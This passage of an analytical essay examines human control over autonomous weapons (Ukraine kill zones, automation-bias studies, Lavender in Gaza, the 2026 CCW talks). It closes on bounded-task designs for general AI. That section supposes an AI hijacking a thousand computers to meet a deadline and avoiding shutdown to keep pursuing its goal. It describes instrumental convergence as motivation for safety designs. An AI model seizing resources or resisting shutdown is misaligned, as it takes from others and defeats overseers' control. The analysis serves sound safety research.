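Zones also grow. The Institute for the Study of War describes the "kill zone" in Ukraine, where drones endanger anyone who moves, as the area within 15 to 20 kilometres of the front line. DW's *Ukraine's kill zone, where drones hunt humans* (May 2026) put it at up to 30 kilometres, and Militarnyi's *The Kill Zone of Modern Warfare* predicts that 50 to 60 kilometres may soon be normal. These figures may not all measure the same thing, and "kill zone" here means that an area is dangerous, not that civilians have left it. However,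 Militarnyi also describes an emerging doctrine under which drones strike any target that enters the zone.

The front in Ukraine is about 1,200 kilometres long. A strip 20 kilometres deep on one side of it covers 24,000 square kilometres, or sixty of the 20-by-20-kilometre boxes in the earlier example, and a strip 60 kilometres deep covers 180. No commander could study recent photographs of all that ground before each launch. Paul Heslop, a UN mine-action adviser in Ukraine, described the battlespace as "a lot deeper, a lot wider and a lot more lethal" in UN News' *Civilian dangers multiply as drones transform Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026).

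Longer flights weaken a limit in the same way. If an army replaces a munition that flies for 40 minutes with one that flies for nine hours, it may keep the same limits on area and target class, but the time in which something can change grows more than thirteenfold.

Defenders of limits can fairly reply that this failure comes from poor execution, often in bad faith, and that announcing a zone without barriers or observation is hardly a limit. Rules could require the commander to have seen the ground recently, and could end his permission to use the weapon there after a set time unless someone checks again. But the same drones that create pressure to widen a zone also make it dangerous to go and check.

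### Many attacks, each within its limits

Suppose a commander accepts a 1% chance that a munition will strike the wrong thing. The ICRC's legal test, taken literally, would forbid the launch, but no weapon has an error rate of zero, and armies accept some risk. If Russia launched 900 to 1,500 V2Us a month, as Beskrestnov estimated, this hypothetical 1% would mean 9 to 15 mistaken strikes a month, even though nobody had authorised a launch with more than a 1% risk.

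The Patriot's record in 2003 is a real example with far lower odds. Its crews were there only to stop ballistic missiles and to defend themselves against missiles that home in on radar. The target class was narrow and military by nature, but the system still classified one friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile and another as a radar-homing missile, and three airmen died.

In 30 days the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Patriots made two fatal errors, or one per 20,500 flights. To be fairly sure of a rate that low, testers would need more than 60,000 trials without an error. Yet because there were so few real targets, two of the eleven known engagements were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 or so batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so that even very unlikely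 failures could cause deaths.

The board also blamed the crews' operating procedure, which was largely automatic, and found that training had taught them to trust the software. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the shootdowns to both human and machine failures. Some of these failures came from poor execution. The board wanted the army to repair the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, set up safe return corridors for them and give operators more control. Corridors are an area limit and would reduce the number of chances for error. But even with these measures, the expected number of errors would rise with the number of flights, so a large enough air campaign would cancel the improvement.

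Limits in their usual form do not control the risk that adds up across launches, because the test covers one attack at a time. A commander can honestly say that he would order each launch again, even if the total risk is more than anyone would have approved in advance. The law only partly addresses this problem. According to the ICRC, attackers may sometimes consider several strikes together when they assess the military advantage, for instance if munitions hunt separate radars that belong to one air-defence system. But the combined attack must be a finite event with defined limits, and unconnected strikes must be judged separately. That rule stops a commander from justifying a poor strike by pointing to a good one elsewhere, but it does not make anyone responsible for keeping a running total of civilian deaths.

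Defenders of limits reply that every weapon accumulates errors in this way, and that a month of shelling could well kill more civilians than a month of limited munitions. This is a fair point where the munitions replace shells. But where jamming used to prevent strikes, a munition that searches by itself adds new ones. Salon reports that drones with autonomous functions are still a small percentage of the millions both sides have used, but that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous ones could plausibly be operating within a few years.

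The ICRC recommends limiting the number of strikes in a single operation, but this does not limit how many operations an army may run. An army could extend the cap to cover a whole formation over a period, such as a set number of launches per brigade per week. It could also stop all launches after the first confirmed error until someone has found the cause, since munitions with the same software make the same mistakes. Both measures require someone to find out what the munitions hit, and a weapon without a video link sends back no picture.

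## Does approving each strike give more control than limiting the weapon?

A person who approves each strike can refuse to attack a bus that has returned to its usual route, a crew that is surrendering, or a farmer on his tractor. Approval therefore seems to address most of the ways limits fail. But some writers think a commander can have enough control before launch, and there is evidence that people sometimes approve targets without really judging them.

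### Three views of control

Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, compares the user of a weapon to an archer in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021). An expert archer cannot touch the arrow after she lets go, but she controls it because she set up the shot with skill, sensed the changing wind and released in a lull. A novice who shoots rashly does not control the arrow, however much he wants to hit the bullseye. On this view, control comes from the quality of the judgement before release. Devitt adds that control weakens as more time passes between the decision and its effect, and as more can go wrong in between.

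Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes that commanders draw up an "advance control directive" setting out what an autonomous weapon may do, much as patients sign an advance care directive telling doctors how to treat them if they become unable to decide. Commanders would first work through the weapon's likely decisions in simulation, slowing it down for a cyber weapon that reacts faster than people can and speeding it up for an undersea drone that does almost nothing for long periods. Devitt argues that training can speed up gut reactions but not careful deliberation, so people should deliberate while there is time. She does not specify which limits a directive should contain, and she leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for one.

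The medical comparison has two weaknesses. A doctor at the bedside can judge whether the patient is in the situation she had in mind when she signed the directive, but nobody is present to make a similar judgment when the radar-box munition strikes. Patients also decide about their own bodies, whereas a commander decides about people who had no say.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher, and Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, take the opposing view. In a 2012 passage that Devitt quotes, Asaro requires that the person who verifies a target and initiates force against it have enough time to deliberate, be well trained and informed, and be accountable. As Devitt summarises their case, a weapon that starts an attack unsupervised in an unstructured environment is not under meaningful human control, because it cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires or adapt when morally relevant circumstances change.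 By this standard, control requires a human decision on each target.

The ICRC wants both limits and supervision. Emily Defina, one of its legal advisers, writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that human input during "earlier phases", such as research, acquisition and training, cannot substitute for control in use. Her position differs from Asaro's because she counts limits on time, place and target type among the controls in use. She wants armies to combine those limits with a controlled environment and with supervision that lets someone step in. Supervision is weaker than approval, because a supervised weapon strikes unless someone stops it.

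### The radar box after five minutes and after five hours

Five minutes after launch, nearly everything the commander in the radar-box example knew when he gave the order is still true. If, as before, something invalidates one of his assumptions every six hours on average, and his photographs were up to date at launch, the chance that all his assumptions still hold is about 99%. After five hours, the munition should no longer exist, because he limited it to two hours. If he had allowed six, the chance at that point would be 43%.

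Devitt's comparison fits the five-minute case fairly well, except that her archer can see the target, while the commander has only described a kind of target. The commander is more like an archer who shoots over a hedge with an arrow that turns towards the first stag it passes. That archer needs to know what else is behind the hedge, and after five minutes the commander probably does. Devitt compares the archer to cruise missiles and loitering munitions that fly to a target a person has selected, which is an easier case.

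If the weapon strikes five hours after the commander's decision, the conditions he judged in the morning may have changed by the afternoon, so comparing it to an arrow weakens the case that he controls the strike. An advance directive could fix this only by shortening the delay, which the two-hour limit already did.

By Asaro's standard, the commander has no control in either case, since nobody has checked the particular radar. This is a weakness in the standard, because the two flights pose very different risks to people living in the box, and the standard gives a commander no credit for choosing the safer one. But Asaro is right that limits are incomplete even on a short flight, since the munition is as likely to mistake a friendly radar for an enemy one after five minutes as after five hours.

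Now suppose the munition has a camera and a working link, and an operator has to approve the strike. Five minutes after launch, her approval adds a check on the individual radar and on anything that has since stopped beside it. In an empty valley, that is a modest gain. After five hours the gain is large, because she sees the current surroundings, while the commander has only the morning's photographs.

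Some of her knowledge also goes out of date. The video may not show whose radar it is, so she needs current positions for her own side's batteries. Her attention also suffers, because watching empty fields for five hours is boring, and Devitt cites research linking boredom to wandering minds and reduced effort. A relief operator would help with that.

If the enemy jams the link, Asaro's standard rules out the strike whether the weapon would fly for five minutes or five hours. That seems right for the five-hour flight. But for a five-minute flight over empty ground, the standard prevents a lawful strike on an air-defence radar while protecting few civilians.

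### How people handle wrong advice

The operator in this example judges what she sees. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation's warning to the UN expert group that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgement, if any.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then judged ten more with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with some of the aircraft's features partly or wholly hidden.

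After each answer, most respondents received a recommendation. The researchers described its source as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also varied at random whether the recommendation was right. Respondents could then keep or change their answer.

Respondents changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of changing was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine. The differences are modest, though, and the figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance, not error. Respondents followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested AI, but when the advisers were still in testing,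 they followed the AI more often.

The respondents were also bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, hardly better than guessing, so they had more reason to take advice than an operator who identifies vehicles every day.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the answer from the picture, cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice about 8% of the time, compared with about 18% for the earlier respondents. These figures are adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI.

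Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a serious drawback of asking people to approve strikes. The figure looks inflated because the researchers seem to have counted every round with AI advice, including rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's own answer. Counted that way, 236 cadets would produce almost exactly the reported 516 trials over five rounds. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

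People sometimes overrule a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Error rates like these make it possible to compare an imperfect approver with a limit. The hypothetical tank-hunting munition described earlier mistook an average of 0.6 lookalikes per flight for tanks, which gave a 45% chance of a false strike. Suppose an operator must confirm each match and wrongly confirms 18% of the false ones. The chance falls to 10%, which is also the best the commander could achieve by shrinking the box from 400 square kilometres to 50. If the operator wrongly confirms only 8%, the chance falls to 5%. Combining that 8% rate with the smaller box brings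 it below 1%, provided the software always misreads the same objects and she judges each of them once.

These results probably overstate how well a drone operator would do. Survey respondents gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas an operator may see from the start that the software has marked an object as a tank. If the software mistakes an excavator under a tarpaulin for a tank because the two look alike, the operator will often make the same mistake.

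### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call published an investigation into Lavender, software that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used to help find suspected militants in Gaza. According to the article, excerpted in Longreads (2024), the army had marked tens of thousands of people as suspects for assassination. One source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

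At that pace, one officer could approve 1,440 people in an eight-hour shift. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the investigation also put Lavender's error rate at 10%. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a civilian man the software had mistaken for a militant.

The IDF (2024) calls the claim that its software selects targets "completely false". It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. Under its rules, an analyst must examine each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides on each strike. The IDF does not say how long these steps take.

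Both accounts could be true, because the IDF describes its rules and the source describes what officers did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) says the disagreement is about what happens after the machine's initial analysis. The 20-second figure is one anonymous person's estimate, which is not enough to establish what was typical. But according to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence officer said in 2023 that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tired analysts are likely reasons for hurried reviews.

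Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing the *Washington Post*, they attribute the results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. That explanation would not show that approving each strike gave much control. Somebody chooses a confidence level in advance, much as somebody chooses how closely a target must match before a munition strikes. If the confidence level determined who was on the list, most of the control came from a limit, and apparently a loose one.

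### The pace of strikes on Iran

Reporting on the American campaign against Iran gives the number of strikes but not the time people spent reviewing them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. American officers used the Maven Smart System, which is built around a Palantir platform. It combines satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence, and presents strike options to commanders. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did what its programmers intended, but that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

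NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* describes an ambition to sort 1,000 objects into friend and foe within an hour. If 20 people shared that work, they could spend 72 seconds on each object. But sorting objects is a different task from approving strikes, and it is unclear how many people approved the strikes on Iran or how many targets planners had chosen before the war. The pace of the strikes could reflect careless approval or months of preparation.

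On the first day of the war, or soon after, a missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American press reports. People familiar with the findings blamed outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite pictures show that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017.

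AI's role is unclear, but a Tomahawk flies to a target that people have chosen, so someone presumably approved this building. If the reports are right, that approval was based on information about nine years old. The radar-box commander had photographs from the same morning, so he knew far more about what he might hit. Approving each target separately gives little control if nobody has looked at the target recently.

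### Can time and training repair approval?

Defenders of approval reply that it was done badly in Gaza and Minab. Asaro's standard already requires time, training and information, so a 20-second check of a target's sex would not have met it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* similarly argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

The cadets' results support this reply, but less firmly than they seem to. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove West Point's training made the difference. The cadets may have been more careful before they arrived, and they took the test three years after the public did. They also had a much higher average practice score than the public, 77% against 52%, although the gap in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores.

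Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as sensible, and it would be in the field if the description were accurate. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A manufacturer's claims about testing could therefore sway even well-trained approvers.

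Better software may also make operators less attentive. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which people made more errors of this kind when their automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has correctly confirmed 200 enemy radars in a row may fail to notice that the next one belongs to her own side.

This research has not tested supervision either. A supervisor who is supposed to veto strikes has to notice problems that the system has failed to flag. The experiment measured whether people act on wrong advice, not whether they notice such problems.

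Reviewers can be given more time for some targets than for others. After three weeks, American forces were hitting 300 to 500 targets a day in Iran, according to a think tank's estimate in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). If one reviewer spent an hour on each target, the work would take 38 to 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A large military can staff that, so hurried reviews of fixed targets are mostly a choice. But adding reviewers would not provide an hour to examine a radar that transmits for one minute, or a missile 20 seconds from a ship. Defina suggests that armies may therefore have to design and use autonomous systems at human speed, which commanders who bought them for their speed will find hard to accept.

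### When each form gives more control

Approving each strike gives more control than limiting the weapon when a target's status can change quickly, as with a requisitioned bus or any person, or when civilians may have moved near the target since launch. But the approver must see the target shortly before impact and have some information that does not come from the software that proposed the strike. She also needs enough time to decide and the freedom to refuse. Without these, she may confirm every false match, and her approval then adds nothing to the limits.

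Limits give more control than approving each strike when the target class is military by nature, the flight is short, and the commander has recently checked the area and can expect it to stay empty. A five-minute flight in the radar box meets these conditions, apart from the risk to friendly radars, but a five-hour flight does not unless the box is somewhere like the open sea. Limits also work better when decisions come too fast for a person to approve each one, as in a ship's defence against missiles.

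Where there is a working link, the ICRC's combination of limits and human approval is better than either alone, mainly because a narrower target class and a smaller area produce fewer false matches. The approver then has fewer proposals to judge and more time for each. An army that loosens its limits because a person will check every strike anyway leaves that person less time for each check.

The remaining difficulty is what the munition should do if the link fails in flight. If it may continue, the commander should set the limits as though no one will approve the strikes. If it must break off, he can allow a larger area and a longer flight, but the enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link.

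## Which limits have governments agreed on?

No treaty sets a maximum flight time or search area for a loitering munition, or specifies which targets it may attack on its own. Existing treaties set such limits only for mines, torpedoes and cluster munitions. In September 2026 the CCW expert group agreed by consensus on a text under which states should restrict autonomous weapons by target, time and place, but the text is not binding. Two months later governments agreed to spend two more years turning it into an international instrument, without deciding whether that instrument will be legally binding.

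### The ICRC's recommendations of 2021

In May 2021 the ICRC asked governments for new binding rules, including two bans. One would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other would cover autonomous weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposed a combination of restrictions:

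- On target class, for instance by allowing only military objectives by nature.
- On duration, area and scale of use, so that a person can judge and control a specific attack.
- On situations of use, for instance by allowing the weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- On how people and the machine work together, so that someone supervises the weapon and can step in and switch it off in time.

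In December 2021 the parties to the CCW held their Sixth Review Conference, a meeting that takes place about every five years. They extended the expert group's work but did not instruct it to negotiate rules, and the ICRC called the decisions "missed opportunities". The group's 2023 report included a short passage on limits. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the passage as saying that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation.

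### The draft of December 2025

From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025 opens with a warning that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. It would prohibit any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures that include these five:

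- A. A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, a human assesses the legal obligations, and ethical considerations receive due regard.
- B. The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements it can undertake autonomously.
- C. The system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation.
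- D. People can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner, "and/or" it has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.
- E. The weapon operates only within a defined perimeter and only against "military objects".

Under Measure B, a state should ensure that its commanders can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, and four of the six operating limits are included as ways to do this. The munition in the radar box would easily meet this standard, because it is limited to one target class, two hours, 400 square kilometres and a single strike. But an army could also write down "any military vehicle, nine hours, the whole sector" and claim that it had restricted all four. The army would fail to meet the standard only if someone could show that its commanders could not foresee what the weapon would do. Unlike the 1996 mine rules, the draft contains no figures that would help to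 show this.

The "and/or" in measure D matters when the enemy is jamming. A drone with only a recall link satisfies the measure's wording, and so does one with only a timer. But operators can't recall the first once its link fails, or call off the second before its time runs out.

The phrase "military objects" in measure E is ambiguous. The usual legal term is "military objective", which includes a civilian bus while soldiers are using it. The ICRC read the phrase as limiting these weapons to targets that are military by nature. That reading is more sensible, because the law already forbids attacks on anything that is not a military objective, so a measure that allowed attacks on all military objectives would add no restriction. But the draft did not define the phrase, and an army that wanted to target requisitioned lorries could have argued for the wider reading.

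The measures omit one of the ICRC's restrictions, which would confine the weapons to places without civilians. Measure E aims only to reduce harm to civilians.

### What the group cut before September 2026

The chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026. Its paragraph on human judgement and control listed four measures but no longer included the restriction to military objects. The ICRC wrote that this removal, together with the lack of any ban on targeting people, significantly undermined the text. It proposed restoring the restriction in plainer words, limiting use to "military objectives by nature". It also suggested banning any autonomous weapon that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person can trigger, the same words the Ottawa Convention uses to define an anti-personnel mine. In November the ICRC was still asking for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people,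 and accounts of the final report do not list either proposal among its contents.

The other limits were still in the July draft. In a statement to the group on 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty listed restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements, and asked governments to keep all of them.

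On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a revised draft. According to an automatic transcript, published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told delegates that one of the measures was essentially in line with the language of the 2023 report, with some clarification to make it operational. He was probably describing the limits on target type, duration and area, because the 2023 passage covers those. If so, the limit on the number of engagements is the least certain to have survived, since the 2023 wording did not include it.

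He had also replaced words such as "substantially" with "material", which he thought less ambiguous. The December version of measure C used "significantly", which had caused concern at a January consultation with observers, according to Acheson (2026) in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. The change does not settle much. If the radar-box munition moved its own boundary two kilometres to follow a signal, its user could call the move immaterial, and a family living in the added strip would disagree.

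The revised draft also left out a paragraph from the December version, under which states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. The chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the paragraph's removal. Switzerland described what remained as a "minimum substantive basis" and warned against any further deletion.

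More deletions followed. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists the deletions from the final text and blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", without identifying which state asked for which cut.

- References to design and development. A commander can set a boundary only if the manufacturer has built in a way to set one and to make the drone obey it, so a text that leaves out design asks armies to use limits without asking anyone to make them possible.
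- References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A day earlier the chair had still been trying to save the disputed terms by explaining them. Area and time limits do little good if nobody knows how often the seeker mistakes a tractor for a tank, so this cut probably weakens the text more than any change to the limits themselves.
- The reference to ethical considerations in measure A.
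- References to international law beyond international humanitarian law. The ICRC had warned that police forces might acquire autonomous weapons that target people, and human rights law, which governs policing, allows force only when it is absolutely necessary.

Limits on target type, time and area are not on this list. Human Rights Watch had asked for them by name three days before the session ended, so it would very likely have reported their removal. In its statement on the last evening, Türkiye also called the measure on mission parameters 36(d), so at least three other measures still came before it. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgement.

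| Limit | ICRC, 2021 | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026, from participants' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | Military objectives by nature | Restrict types of target; "military objects" only | Types of target probably kept; "military objects" dropped |
| People as targets | Ban | No ban | No ban |
| Duration | Limit | Restrict | Probably kept |
| Area | Limit | Restrict; defined perimeter | Restriction probably kept; the perimeter seems to have gone with measure E |
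| Number of engagements | Limit on scale of use | Restrict | Kept in July, uncertain afterwards |
| Situation of use | Only where there are no civilians, for instance | No separate limit | No separate limit reported |
| Changes the system makes to its own parameters | Ban on unpredictable weapons | No significant change without a human | Measure kept; wording changed to "material" |
| Deactivation | Supervision and timely deactivation | Deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both | Probably kept |

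The group adopted the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The chair dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. On Friday evening the chair had announced that the group would "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice of treating a meeting as still on its last official day until it finishes.

### What Türkiye put on record

Türkiye's delegate understood paragraph 36(d) to leave room for functions authorised in advance. According to the United Nations transcript, she said these include functions "for self-protection and navigation".

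Türkiye's reading mostly follows from the wording of the earlier drafts, which barred a system from changing its own parameters but not from acting within them. A munition that picks one radar out of five inside its assigned area has not changed its parameters. Under this reading, the constraint on the system depends entirely on how widely the commander set those parameters.

Allowing self-protection could widen the range of targets a weapon may attack. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack radars and also authorises it to strike anything that fires at it. If a soldier shoots at the drone with a rifle, it may attack him, so its target profile includes people even though its target class is narrow. The drone has still not modified its parameters, because the commander approved self-protection before launch. Changes of route are less worrying. A drone that detours around a jammer may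 cross ground its commander never studied, but that adds little danger if it cannot strike there.

Türkiye, one of the 128 states that agreed on the text, also qualified its agreement. Its delegate said that the text creates no new legal obligations and that the word "must" in it only reflects duties a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and the delegate said that joining the consensus did not mean accepting those formulations as customary law. Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument.

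### The American directive

The United States has an internal rule on time and area. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires testing to show that an autonomous weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If the weapon cannot do that, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues. The 2012 version of this clause mentioned only the timeframe.

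This rule is firmer than the group's text because it applies to design and testing and specifies what the weapon must do when it reaches a limit. A munition under the rule should stop searching when its two hours end, even if it has fuel left.

The clause is also weak because its only measure is what the commander intends. If he intends a munition to search 24,000 square kilometres for nine hours, one that does so complies. The directive has other safeguards, including a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this clause does not require him to set tighter limits on area or time. The directive is also department policy, not law, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

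The 2023 version seems to have still been in force in late 2026. In a draft dated 3 November, Lundgren and Wood cite its definition as the American one, although they point out that Britain has replaced its own earlier doctrine. This evidence is indirect and concerns the definition, not the clause on time and area.

The United States therefore opposes a treaty but not limits as such. On 3 September the American delegate said that the chair's draft already dealt well with prohibitions and regulation. He wanted the text to state existing law accurately and clearly mark anything that was not law.

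### What governments wanted in November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the report. General Assembly resolution 80/57 had called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and pressure for a binding treaty had been growing. Brazil spoke for 39 parties and three observer states, including France, Germany and Peru, in its *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). They said they were ready to "move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). France and Germany are large arms producers, so the disagreement is not simply between states that make weapons and states that don't.

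A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate "an instrument", which need not be binding. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority of its members cannot make decisions alone.

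Governments' positions before the conference were these:

- Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control matters, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control, and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. If every state chooses its own methods, limits on duration and area become a national preference.
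- The United States opposed a binding agreement, as did Israel.
- The United Kingdom asked for a new mandate that built on the September report and could "command broad support". It was not among the 42 states of 2025, and its statement did not call for a treaty.
- France said in September that it could live with the chair's draft, which was not a treaty, and that governments could refine it later. Its signature and Germany's on the 2025 statement are the clearest evidence of how far the two were willing to go.
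- Peru had joined the same statement. Its ambassador also chaired the committee that prepared the decision on autonomous weapons, a role that required him to be impartial.
- Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and argued that more deliberation would not resolve the disputes that had surfaced in the group's last week.
- China hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept.
- The ICRC, which attends as an observer, wanted governments to begin negotiating a new protocol, as ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) set out in August.

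The conference ended on Saturday 21 November, after five days. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", the Swiss president of the conference explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He expected the work to clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

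Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried in The News International, attributes the weak outcome to Russia's opposition. It quotes a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws, who said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC wrote of a missed opportunity, a phrase it had first used five years earlier.

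Unlike in 2021, the group has an agreed characterisation of the weapons and an agreed list of measures to start from, and its task is to produce an instrument, not just to discuss one. These early accounts do not mention whether the conference also endorsed the September text, which was the group's first recommendation. During the two years, governments can reintroduce the dropped limits, and any government that dislikes the surviving ones can try again to remove them.

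If the group finishes on time, it will report in late 2028. Until then, the general law of armed conflict governs these weapons, along with the mine rules where they apply and any limits each army sets for itself. States that want binding limits sooner could negotiate outside the CCW, as Canada and its partners did over landmines in 1997. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive. Such a treaty would probably start without Russia, the United States or Israel.

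## How do task-limited designs for general AI set their limits?

Unlike a loitering munition, a general AI system might look for ways around its limits, because getting around them can help it score well on a task. Researchers have therefore proposed several designs for task-limited AI, meaning general AI that does one bounded task with limited time, resources and reach. Some try to leave the system with nothing to gain from exceeding its limits. Most of the designs exist only as theory or small experiments.

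### Why a bounded task seems safer

Suppose a company tells an AI system to make the best enzymes it can for breaking down a common plastic, with no end date. More computers, money and laboratory time would always help, and the system could achieve nothing more once someone switched it off. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that agents with very different goals would therefore tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. This tendency is usually called instrumental convergence.

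Alexander Turner and colleagues later supported the idea with theorems about which behaviour is best under most possible goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that these theorems are weak evidence about how a particular agent will behave, because they describe what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values. It adds that feasible technical fixes might remove the threat.

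A bounded task is one possible fix. If the company asks for one enzyme that meets a written specification within 24 hours, neither extra computers nor staying switched on would help the AI with that task after the deadline.

The deadline does not limit how much effort the system spends before it, however. Suppose the system chooses whichever plan is most likely to deliver the enzyme on time. If one rented computer gives a 96% chance and a thousand hijacked ones give 99.9%, it will hijack the thousand. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page on a website where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published much of his work on the subject, therefore requires that a goal stop rising in value as the system spends more effort on it. One way to do this is to count any plan with at least a 95% chance as a full success, so that the thousand computers add nothing. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* extends the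 requirement to every process inside the system, since a part that improves its memory efficiency "as far as possible" would still have an open-ended goal.

### Drexler: many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes building advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a general agent. Each service would deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". One might translate and another might design circuits, while others would develop new services when customers asked for them. The collection could take on any task, but no single system would need an open-ended goal.

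Developers would set the limits in several ways:

- Time and resources. Each service gets a fixed allowance for a task that ends. Drexler argues that a system built for such tasks need not seek self-preservation or more resources, however intelligent it is.
- Information and communication. Developers decide what passes into and out of each component, even if they cannot read its inner workings.
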